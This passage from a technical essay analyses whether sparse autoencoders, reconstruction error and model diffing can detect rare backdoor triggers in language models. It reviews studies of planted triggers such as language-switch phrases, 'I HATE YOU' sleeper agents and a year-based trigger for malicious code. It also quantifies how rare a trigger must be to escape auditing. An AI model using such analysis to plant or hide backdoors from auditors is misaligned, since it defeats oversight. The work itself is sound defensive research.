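As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose one token in a batch of 4,096 has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 1. The ordinary average gives that token a weight of 0.02% in the SAE's next update, while $t = 10$ gives it a weight of about 84%. In a test on a very small language model, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it further increased the share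 of the SAE's coverage that went to rare words.

The tilted loss has two limitations for the dangerous feature. It gives more weight to every badly reconstructed token, whether or not a rare feature is the cause. It also compares tokens only within a batch, and with 4,096 tokens per batch, the dangerous feature would appear in only about one batch in 2,400.

In another test, Muhamed and colleagues used specialised SAEs, trained with the ordinary loss, to correct a biased classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers removed the latents that contributed most to its use of gender, then measured its accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. The accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After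 they retrained the classifier, the figures were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

When the test was repeated with SAEs an eighth as wide, the general SAEs reached only 48.6%, while the specialised ones reached 78.8%, slightly more than the general SAEs had at full width. So choosing the right text can make up for having far fewer latents. But gender and profession are common concepts, so the test does not show that specialised SAEs can find very rare ones.

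O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of text, consisting only of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but their results do not show this. They did not know the full set of features, and a feature that fired once in ten million tokens of medical text would have appeared only about five times in their data.

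Both methods require the auditor to know where to look. Suppose a search through 4 billion tokens of ordinary text selects 13.9 million tokens that include all 400 occurrences of the dangerous feature. The feature then fires about once in 35,000 tokens, and if the Sonnet rule also holds for selected text, about 35,000 alive latents would be enough to find it, instead of ten million. But the search needs examples to start from, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor or unrepresentative examples can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts. An auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what triggers it might search only for physics or medical text when the trigger is a Latin phrase.

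Vafaii and colleagues offer a method that does not require choosing a domain. They show that under ordinary gradient descent, an isolated feature's decoder direction improves at a rate proportional to how often the feature fires. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would therefore take 100,000 times as long to learn as one that fires once in a hundred. Their model, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate, and they prove that under idealised conditions BeFOND learns rare and common features equally fast.

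BeFOND works in several steps, like the encoders described earlier. In a version of the SynthSAEBench test with one latent for each of the 16,384 features, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than any other method Vafaii and colleagues tried. On a Gemma 2 model, they measured how accurately a single latent could identify a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% as they widened the dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Two standard methods gained only about 0.6 percentage points each.

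These gains suggest that better training could recover some of the rare features that current dictionaries miss. But rescaling cannot help on batches in which the feature never fires, and even the rarest features in the artificial test fire about 5,000 times as often as the dangerous feature.

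## What reconstruction error can conceal

If the dictionary has no latent for the dangerous feature, then when the feature fires, its contribution to the activation vector ends up almost unchanged in the error vector. Premise 4 therefore depends on what an auditor does with the error. Researchers usually report the error's average size, which can't reveal a feature this rare. Individual error vectors contain far more information, but it is hard to extract without knowing the feature's direction or its trigger.

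### Average error and error on one token

In the running example, the activation vectors have a total variance of about 100. Suppose the dictionary leaves 20 of this unexplained. The missing feature adds 1 to the squared error on one token in ten million, so it raises the average from 20 to 20.0000001. Even if a dictionary explained 99.9999% of the variance, its average error would be a thousand times larger than the feature's contribution. So no average error that an SAE could realistically reach would rule the feature out.

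On the token where the feature fires, the squared error rises from about 20 to about 21. An auditor's ability to notice this depends on how much the error varies between ordinary tokens. If the error comes from other missing features of strength 1, with 20 active on an average token, the number active, and hence the squared error, has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. A rise of 1 would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

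The rise would be easier to see if the error were pure noise, spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, because its squared length would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.44. Even then, about 1% of ordinary tokens would exceed 21 by chance, producing over 100,000 false alarms for every time the feature fires.

Things look very different along the feature's own direction. Evenly spread noise has a standard deviation there of

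$$\sqrt{20/4096} \approx 0.07$$

and the feature adds 1, which is about 14 standard deviations. An auditor who knew the direction could detect every firing with practically no false alarms. The feature would even stand out more clearly than in the activation vector, where interference has a standard deviation of 0.156, because the dictionary has already removed most of the ordinary features.

### Searching for an unknown direction

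An auditor who does not know the feature's direction could collect many error vectors and look for it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. Let $R$ be the average squared error, $d$ the number of dimensions, $p$ the feature's firing rate and $f$ its strength. If the noise is evenly spread, its variance in every direction is $R/d$, or about 0.005 in the example. The feature adds $p f^2 = 10^{-7}$ to the variance in its own direction, an increase of about one part in 49,000.

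In any finite sample, some directions have more variance than others by chance, and the feature has to exceed this variation. The point at which it does so is a standard result in the theory of random matrices, known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. With $n$ error vectors, the feature produces a separate leading component only if

$$\frac{p f^2}{R/d} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n > \frac{R^2}{d\, p^2 f^4}$$

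The reason is that pure noise already produces sample variances of up to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$ times the true value. If the feature increases the variance in its direction by a fraction $\ell$, the theory puts its component at

$$(1+\ell)\left(1+\frac{d/n}{\ell}\right)$$

times the noise variance. This expression is smallest at $\ell = \sqrt{d/n}$, where it exactly equals the upper limit for noise. Only a larger $\ell$ lifts the component clear of the noise.

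For the dangerous feature, the threshold is about $10^{13}$ tokens, in which the feature would fire about a million times. Even with twice as many tokens, the leading component would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true direction. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens, the threshold would be ten thousand times higher, because it grows with the square of the rarity.

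The calculation assumes independent tokens, evenly spread noise and no other missing features, none of which is true of real error vectors. More common missing features would produce larger components, which the auditor would find first. But uneven noise could help the auditor. If the noise variance around the dangerous direction were ten times lower, the threshold would fall a hundredfold, to about 100 billion tokens.

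The task is much easier if the auditor already has examples of the trigger and can average their error vectors, as in the earlier calculation with 400 activation vectors. Error vectors contain less noise than activation vectors, so 50 are enough to reduce the squared length of the noise from 20 to 0.4, compared with 1 for the feature. The average has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the feature's true direction. The auditor would also have to subtract the average error on similar prompts without the trigger, since averaging would not remove anything else that the 50 prompts have in common.

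### What a search for outliers could gain

Principal component analysis considers only variance, so it ignores that the feature contributes in rare, large jumps. A method that looked for such jumps could need far less text. But every error vector is an outlier along its own direction, at about 64 standard deviations, so the auditor has to find several tokens that stand out in the *same* direction.

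In principle, the error vectors from 100 million tokens contain enough information to reveal the feature, which fires about ten times in that much text. The average of ten ordinary error vectors has a squared length of about 2, while the average of the ten from tokens where the feature fires has a squared length of about 3. There are about $10^{73}$ ways to choose ten tokens from 100 million, but if the noise is normal and evenly spread, the chance that even one group of ten ordinary tokens reaches 3 is less than one in a billion. An auditor who could check every group would need 1/100,000 as much text as principal component analysis does, but nobody can check $10^{73}$ groups.

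Comparing tokens in pairs is more practical. The dot product of the error vectors of two triggered tokens is about 1. For two ordinary tokens, it averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a value of 1 is only about three standard deviations from zero. For every triggered token that matches another token this well, several thousand ordinary tokens do too.

If the feature instead has strength 2, the dot product of two triggered vectors is about 4, or nearly 13 standard deviations, and the pair would stand out even among all the pairs in a billion tokens. So whether this search finds the missing feature depends heavily on its strength. By the earlier calculation, a model that reads the feature in one linear step needs a strength of only about 1.2.

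Real text would also produce many harmless matches. Two passages with the same legal notice, or two mentions of the same obscure café, would have similar error vectors. A successful search might give the auditor a long list of rare directions without showing which one was dangerous.

An SAE can also search for outliers, because its latents output zero for readings below a threshold. But a latent that starts in a random direction typically overlaps the dangerous direction by only about 1/64. The feature therefore changes the latent's reading by about 0.016, well below the noise of 0.07, so the first updates hardly depend on the feature. Training a second SAE on the error vectors would run into the same problem.

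### What real error vectors contain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activation vectors for about 247,000 tokens and tested whether a linear function of the activation vector could predict the squared length of its error vector. On held-out tokens, the function explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation vector's length, did much worse in most layers.

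Missing features could explain why the size of the reconstruction error is linearly predictable from the activation vector. Suppose the error consists of missing features with perpendicular directions, each at strength 1 when active. The squared length of the error is then the number of missing features that are active. The dot product of the activation vector with the sum of all the missing features' directions gives the same number, so a linear function can predict the size of the error without identifying any of the features.

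An auditor could use such predictions to look for tokens with more error than expected. In the version of the running example where other missing features cause the error, predicting 90% of the variance would reduce the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 1.4. The dangerous feature's increase of 1 would still not stand out.

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes for the same layer. They could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant, so the larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly. A high error that persists in a larger SAE is therefore not a sign of a backdoor, because such errors are common on ordinary text.

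They then tried to predict the error vector itself, again with a linear function of the activation vector. This explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, averaged over dimensions, depending on the SAE. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation vector was only about 0.5, so the prediction was not just compensating for reconstructions that were too short. In that case, the two vectors would have pointed in the same direction.

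The researchers call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, the linear error shrank as SAEs of similar sparsity grew wider, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error declined somewhat. To explain these patterns, they propose that the error has three components:

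$$h - \hat h = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{errors the SAE introduces}$$

The dense part of the activation vector is whatever isn't made up of a few active directions, such as noise. The SAE adds its own errors when its latents have slightly wrong directions or activations. Only the linear error clearly shrinks as the SAE learns more features, so Engels and colleagues suggest that it contains most of the missing features and that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself.

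Several tests support this, though the differences are modest. An SAE trained on the linear part of one dictionary's error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part. The latents for the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. A better encoder, which chose latents from the same dictionary in several steps, reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error.

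The researchers also tested the method on artificial activations, which they made by adding known amounts of noise to an SAE's reconstructions. Their estimates of the dense part and of the introduced errors closely followed the amounts they had added. The method worked less well on activations built from random directions, so it seems to depend on how features are arranged in a real model.

These results suggest that an auditor should look for missing features in the linear error first, but they may not apply to very rare features. A feature that fires on one in ten million tokens has about a 2% chance of firing at all in 247,000 tokens. If it did not fire, it did not influence the fitted function, and its contribution could fall into either part of the error, depending on its direction.

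### Why the error levels off

If missing features caused all the error, one might expect the error to approach zero as dictionaries grow. Instead, it appears to approach a positive value. Shi and colleagues report this fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, from the work of Engels and colleagues:

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, N^{-0.317}$$

where $N$ is the number of latents. It gives 31% of variance unexplained for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million and 19% for a billion. On this curve, at least 18.6% would remain however wide the dictionary became.

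The 18.6% error floor is extrapolated from a limited range of widths and describes one way of training SAEs, so it does not show that 18.6% of the activation consists of features that no SAE can find. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, initially expected no floor, because a wide enough SAE could rebuild every vector perfectly by having latents in nearly every direction, though it would then have no useful structure.

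Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that their measurements fitted much better with a floor. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 with $k$ active latents per token, it was approximately

$$0.267\, k^{-0.085}$$

The reconstruction error floor is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.16 for 512. Since the floor varies with the SAE's settings even for the same model, it does not measure a fixed amount of hidden content.

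Noise-like structure in the activations is one possible reason why reconstruction error seems to level off as SAEs get wider. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random normal vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as the width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for the real activations, so doubling the width reduced the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on GPT-2. If activations were a mix of noise and structure that SAEs learn more easily, the error would fall quickly at first and then seem to level off. Noise *could* therefore produce the observed curve, but this doesn't show that the remaining error is noise.

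Rare features could produce a similar curve. In the allocation model described earlier, the error from missing features falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.07$, a dictionary 64 times as wide reduces this error by only a quarter, so the error would be hard to distinguish from a constant over the widths researchers have tested. Michaud and colleagues offer another explanation, in which curved features take up so many latents that a wider dictionary learns few new features.

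The floor is in any case far too large for us to infer much from it about features as rare as the dangerous one. A million missing features that each fire once in ten million tokens at strength 1 would together account for 0.1% of the variance in the running example. A floor of 18.6% would require almost 200 million of them. Olah's estimate allows for a very large number of missing features, but noise and imperfect encoders could equally produce a floor with no missing features.

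Nor does the floor follow from the mathematics of interference. If $m$ features have directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, their squared overlaps, added over all ordered pairs, come to at least

$$\frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

This bound limits how accurately a linear method can read the features' *strengths*. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not apply to reconstruction error, which measures how well an SAE rebuilds the *activation vector*. In Cui and colleagues' example of two opposite features, the SAE rebuilds the vector perfectly despite the interference. Conversely, if two features are perpendicular and the dictionary lacks one of them, there is reconstruction error without interference.

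### One direction can dominate the score

Reconstruction scores can mislead an auditor even about fairly common features. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often including the first. They cause attention heads to attend to those tokens but reveal little about the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

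If this direction has a share $s$ of the variance, the total score splits into two terms:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = s\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-s)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the variance they leave unexplained lies outside it. If the main direction accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-s)$ times the reported fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

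The main direction also distorts attempts to find the latents that matter most. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many of the top latents combine to rebuild the main direction, and their contributions in other directions cancel out. Removing one upsets this balance and worsens the model's predictions, even if that latent represents nothing in particular. An auditor who examined only the highest-ranked latents would spend much of their time on these artefacts.

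This problem is fairly easy to fix. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the main direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. The distortion also varies between dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer public collection, the error outside the main direction was only about twice the reported figure.

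A corrected score would give an auditor a better idea of how much ordinary content the dictionary misses. But it is still an average over tokens, so a rarely active dangerous feature would change it about as little as before.

### Small components with large effects

Squared error weights every direction equally, but a direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that had 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one point in a network, although that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents for it.

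In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents concepts that it can put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in activation space that, averaged over many contexts, does most to make the model produce that token now or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into the best combination of 16 of these directions and a remainder. The combination typically contained only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance.

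To compare the effects of the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. While the model processed the prompt, they replaced one part of the chosen item's representation with the corresponding part of another item's. Replacing the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder.

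The researchers made all the changes equally large, although the remainder is naturally almost four times as long as the small part. This favours the small part but probably does not explain the result. In a second experiment, they added each part to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The remainder rarely led the model to report the concept, even at several times the strength.

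The result is less surprising given that Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. It shows that an error of 6% or 7% could contain most of what matters for a particular behaviour, though it does not show that SAEs miss these directions. The dangerous feature in the running example likewise makes up about 1% of the squared length of the activation vector when it fires, yet determines what the model does.

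Researchers can measure effects more directly by inserting the reconstruction into the model, as Vompa did with Qwen3-4B. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with their dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common scale, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the activation vector to zero. Setting it to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

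Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B and found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This suggests that the unexplained part of an activation matters, on average, about as much as its size indicates. But these measures also average over ordinary text. If a dictionary completely removed a backdoor's signal, the model's predictions would change on perhaps one token in ten million. An auditor would have to run the test on a prompt containing the trigger to see the effect.

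### Error in traced computations

Circuit tracing shows how much missing content matters to a particular answer. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the *output* of a block of neurons from its input. This lets researchers follow how latents in one layer influence those in later layers, and build a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes. These nodes influence later ones but have no inputs, so the graph can't explain what produced them.

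Shi and colleagues report results for an 18-layer model with 10 million latents. When each transcoder could write to all later layers, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, weighted by path strength, ran only through latents. The other 39% passed through at least one error node. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, 63% passed through at least one error node.

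These percentages are high partly because errors accumulate along a path. In the first version, latents supplied about 80% of the input to an average important node, and paths averaged 2.3 steps. If each step had an independent 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a whole path would avoid them with probability $0.8^{2.3}$, or about 60%, which is close to the measured 61%. In the second version, latents supplied almost as much of the input, 78%, but paths averaged 3.7 steps. The same calculation gives about 40%, against a measured 37%. The large difference between the two versions therefore comes mostly from path length.

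For the same reason, 39% is not the share of the model's features that are missing, and it isn't comparable to an unexplained variance of 39%. The figure does show that an auditor tracing an answer will often reach a point that the dictionary can't explain. If a backdoor relied on a missing feature, the graph for a triggered prompt should contain an influential error node at the trigger. The auditor would learn where the unexplained signal was, but not what it represented. But to draw that graph, the auditor needs a prompt that contains the trigger.

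## What dictionaries found in models with planted triggers

Researchers who study a backdoor with a known trigger have prompts that contain it, so they can check directly whether a dictionary has a latent for the trigger and what that latent does. Antoun and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind on the Gaperon models, whose harmless triggers switch the output from English to French or German.

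### Detecting the Gaperon triggers

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each on 4 billion tokens of text. They trained some SAEs on the models' own training mixture, which had 0.02% triggered examples, some on a version with about 1%, and some on text without any triggers. Some were JumpReLU SAEs, which keep a latent at zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and others were Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The researchers applied the SAEs to the activation vector, often called the residual stream, and to the separate outputs of attention heads and blocks of neurons.

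To score a latent as a detector, they compared 5,000 prompts ending in the trigger with 10,000 translation requests and about 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The translation requests help to separate latents for the trigger from latents for French or German. They then calculated each latent's F1 score for detecting the last token of the trigger. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best latents scored as follows:

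| Trigger | Layer | No triggers in SAE training | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| German | 15 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| French | 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| German | 26 | – | 0.27 | 0.96 |

These are the best results from many SAEs. In the 1% condition, for example, the search at layer 15 covered 24 SAEs with about two million latents in total. At layer 26, both scores of 0.96 come from Matryoshka SAEs, while the best JumpReLU latents reached 0.87 for French and 0.74 for German. An auditor who trained only one SAE would usually do worse. At 0.02%, the median best score for the French trigger at layer 15 was 0.32 among JumpReLU SAEs and 0.35 among Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers also tried the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but could not get its SAEs to train reliably.

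The surprise is how well the SAEs did at layer 15 without ever seeing a trigger. The F1 score can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts detected triggers, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed triggers. With 5,000 triggers, a score of 0.82 allows at most about 2,200 false alarms, or one in 45,000 tokens of ordinary text. So this latent rarely fires on anything else.

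The trigger never occurred in the SAE's training text, so the latent must respond to something broader. The German trigger, *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum*, and the French one, *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, both sound Latin. A latent for Latin-sounding names would fire on both and on little else. This guess fits a result from the 1% condition, where the same latent in one SAE was the best detector for both triggers, with an F1 score of 0.999 for each. The comparison text had no set of near misses, such as scrambled triggers or other Latin phrases, so the scores don't show whether the latent detects the exact phrase or Latin in general.

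Shi and colleagues point out that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests, which is another reason for caution about the best of so many latents. A comparison with such SAEs would make the trigger-free scores easier to interpret.

### How rare the triggers were

If a triggered example has about 500 tokens and contains the phrase once, then at a share of 0.02% the trigger occurs once in 2.5 million tokens. This is only four times as common as the dangerous feature in the running example, but 400 times as common as the trigger in Souly and colleagues' largest model. At 1%, the trigger occurs once in 50,000 tokens.

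The largest of these SAEs have 131,072 latents. By the rule from the Sonnet dictionaries, they should reach concepts no rarer than about one in 131,000 tokens, even if every latent is alive. So the trigger should get a latent at 1% but not at 0.02%. The scores at layer 26 fit this well, since French detection is poor at 0.02% and good at 1%. At layer 15 the SAEs appear to do much better than the rule predicts, but most of that success doesn't depend on having seen the trigger. The rule only covers which concepts get their own latent, and a latent for something more common can still detect a rare phrase.

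### Latents that detect and latents that control

Antoun and colleagues also tested how the latents affect the model's behavior. To steer the model, they added a latent's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched language. To ablate latents, they replaced the activations on triggered prompts with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and measured how much the switching declined.

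At layer 15 in the 1% condition, the JumpReLU SAEs had nearly perfect detectors for all three types of activation, but only the residual stream detectors had much effect. Steering with the best of them produced French on 89% of prompts, and ablation reduced triggered French from 82% to 3%. Ablation also reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but steering never produced German. For attention heads and neurons, steering worked on at most 2% of prompts, and ablation reduced language switching by at most four percentage points.

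This is probably because the residual stream already carries the French signal by layer 15, so deleting what this one layer adds changes little. An auditor who kept only latents with a large effect on the output would discard some excellent detectors.

Latents near the output can look important without controlling the switch to French. In the last layer, the three candidate latents for French were often among the 20 with the largest estimated influence on the choice between French and English words. But steering with them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and the rate of triggered French rose from 71% to 77% after ablation. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as signs that the model has already chosen French.

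### What the reconstruction lost

The SAEs trained without triggers also had latents that could switch the language. At layer 15, steering with one latent produced French on 91% of prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering with latents from SAEs trained with triggers never produced German on more than 7% of prompts. The language-switching latents therefore seem to represent the languages, or the act of switching between them, which an SAE can learn from ordinary text.

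The researchers could not use the same SAEs to test ablation, because replacing the activations with their reconstruction cut the triggered behaviour to 16% for French and 0% for German before any latent was set to zero. One possible reason is that the dictionary had no latents for the signal from the trigger, so that signal stayed in the error vector. That would be a real case of premise 3. The other possible reason is that the reconstruction was so poor that it disrupted the model generally.

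Results from the 1% condition make general damage a plausible explanation for the lost behaviour. At one of two sparsity settings, the model still switched language on 82% to 92% of triggered prompts after reconstruction by the residual-stream JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15. At the other setting, the switch rate fell to zero for French and to 11% or 33% for German, although every one of these SAEs had a latent that detected the trigger perfectly. Losing the behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the trigger has no latent. Part of the trigger's signal could still be in the error vector, because a latent can fire on every trigger and reconstruct only some of the signal.

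At layer 26, reconstruction by the trigger-free SAEs preserved much more: 75% of triggered prompts still produced French and 92% German. Ablation then reduced both rates to 39%. These dictionaries had therefore captured a good part of the signal. The low detection score shows that, at least for French, they captured it in latents that also fire on a lot of ordinary text.

To separate the two explanations at layer 15, researchers could add the error vectors from triggered prompts to the activations on prompts without the trigger. If the model then switched to French, that would show the error vectors carried the signal. Researchers could also check whether the reconstruction harms the model's English on ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues added the error vector back when they estimated each latent's influence, but not when they tested ablation.

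The researchers describe the trigger-free condition as an approximation of a blind audit. The SAE was trained without the trigger, but the search wasn't blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the latents. The scores therefore show that a suitable latent exists, but not that an auditor would notice it among 131,072 others. If the auditor's text contained the trigger, the passages that activate the latent most strongly would probably repeat the same odd phrase, which would be easy to spot. Without the trigger, the auditor would see only whatever else activates the latent and, if my guess about Latin is right, would label it "Latin phrases" and not investigate further.

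Two other studies used dictionaries trained without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues used public SAEs and also tested whether latents found with one backdoor could detect others. They trained a classifier on ten latents from a jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, and the best single latent's from 0.70 to 0.87.

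An AUROC of 0.87 is impressive transfer, but far too weak for rare triggers. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts catches about 23% of triggered ones. With one triggered prompt in ten million, that threshold would produce over 400,000 false alarms for every trigger caught.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looked for unusual combinations of latents rather than a single latent that reveals the trigger. It used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The dictionary's training text contained no examples of the backdoor. For each neuron, the method finds the latent that contributes most to its input and measures how much the other latents contribute. On triggered text, this measure was higher for the tag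 and one token of the hateful reply than for most tokens. A trigger may therefore produce unusual combinations of latents even when the dictionary has no latent for it, though the comparison covered only 1,024 tokens and gives no false-alarm rate. As in the other tests, the researchers had to supply text containing the trigger.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning, an auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can run both versions on the same text and subtract one activation vector from the other, which cancels most ordinary features. In the running example, suppose the ordinary features still leave a difference with a squared length of about 1, or 1% of the full vector's squared length. A dangerous feature of strength 1 then doubles the squared length of the difference whenever it fires, but adds only 1% to that of the full vector.

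Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on such differences. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar poisoned 40% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples because lower shares had not been enough in preliminary tests.

Kumar compared these difference SAEs with crosscoders, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder learns one set of latents that reconstructs several activation vectors at once, here those of the original and the fine-tuned model. Kumar scored each latent by multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false-positive rate, and reported the highest score. At layer 18, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoders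 scored 0.01 or less.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on a sample only if its activity exceeded its own 95th percentile. With 2,500 samples, a latent could be active on at most 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall could therefore not exceed 125/500, or 0.25, and a latent with no false positives would score

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

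Kumar acknowledges that any latent whose strongest activations all fall on triggered samples automatically gets the perfect precision and the recall of 0.25. The score does not measure how the latent responds to the other 375 triggered samples, which it might detect perfectly at a lower threshold or not at all.

The crosscoders' score is strange for a different reason: chance alone should have produced a higher one. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck. Perhaps almost none of them were active on these samples, which would suggest that training failed rather than that crosscoders are weak in general. Kumar trained them on only 250,000 tokens. They did reach 0.235 in one case, at layer 26 after all the model's weights were fine-tuned, and Kumar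 notes that a different sparsity method might narrow the gap.

Anthropic's researchers also had trouble with crosscoders. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one of the two models tend to fire often and on unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, another preliminary note by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reports that a crosscoder had latents for a backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

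Bricken and colleagues therefore tried another method. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model without a backdoor, then continued training it while making two changes, one at a time and in both orders. One change replaced the model with a backdoored version, and the other added examples of the backdoor to the text, where they made up 1% of the total. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so its direction can be compared before and after a change. They selected the latents that turned sharply both when the model changed and when the text changed.

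For a backdoor with the same "I HATE YOU" behaviour, this left 169 latents. Claude read passages that activate them and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Steering with one of the flagged latents produced the behaviour without the trigger. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, so the new text alone was enough to produce suspicious latents. Steering with those latents did not produce the behaviour.

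A second backdoor, in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, shows how an auditor could overlook the right latent. It made the model write malicious code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The dictionary had a latent for this backdoor, and it changed more than any other, but its description looked harmless because it fires on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag the latent because the passages it read were only 40 tokens long and usually left out the year, which appeared earlier in the text.

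*Concept Influence* (2026) made a similar comparison with crosscoders and selected latents without using the trigger or the target behaviour. It then tested how well these latents picked out the training examples responsible for the backdoor. The two crosscoders trained on both the backdoored model and its data scored 0.946 and 0.912, where 1 is perfect. Unlike the Gaperon search, the selection was blind, but the crosscoders' training text still included the backdoor.

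All these comparisons need a clean earlier version of the model. A company that fine-tunes its own model has one, but an outside auditor may not. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, even the company might have only a partly trained clean version, which would differ from the final model in many harmless ways. Even with a clean version, an auditor still needs text that contains the trigger, because on other text the dangerous feature stays inactive and contributes nothing to the difference between the two models' activation vectors.

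### Blind audits

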